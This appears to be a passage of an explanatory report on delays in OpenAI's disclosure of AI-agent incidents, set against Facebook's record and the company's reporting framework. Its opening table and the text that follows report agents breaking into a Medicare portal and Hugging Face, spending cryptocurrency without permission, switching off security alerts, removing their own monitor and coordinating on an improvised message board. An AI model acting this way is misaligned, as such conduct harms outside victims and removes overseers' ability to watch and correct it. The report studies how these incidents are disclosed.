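| Agent broke into the Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days |
| Agent spent cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | Mid-October | Over 3 months |
| Agent switched off security alerts | 3 October | 20 October | 17 days |
| Agent removed its monitor | 6 October | 20 October | 14 days |

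Even the Medicare delay was much shorter than the roughly two years Facebook took to gather evidence against the weight it gave angry reactions. But a break-in is easier to recognise than a gradual shift in a feed, and the victim needs to know sooner.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, after searching the logs of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in a week after that. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. Most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the break-in, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents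 would have saved at most about a month.

The improvement in October may be partly an illusion, because on 20 October nobody could have reported an October incident more than 20 days late. If OpenAI finds another October incident in January, the average delay for October will rise. A fair comparison has to wait until the company has had as long to search October's logs as it had to search June's.

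Noticing a problem also did not always lead to action. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board, and that another team had seen an agent using it a month earlier. The staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. Facebook employees had similar trouble getting their warnings acted on.

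OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set deadlines for the company's own disclosures on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Both October cases met the longer deadline, even counting from the day of the incident. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, so outsiders may hear last about the break-ins that matter most to them.

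Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders, but that may not have helped with the wiki incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said, according to Fortune, that they had known for weeks but executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

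The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.
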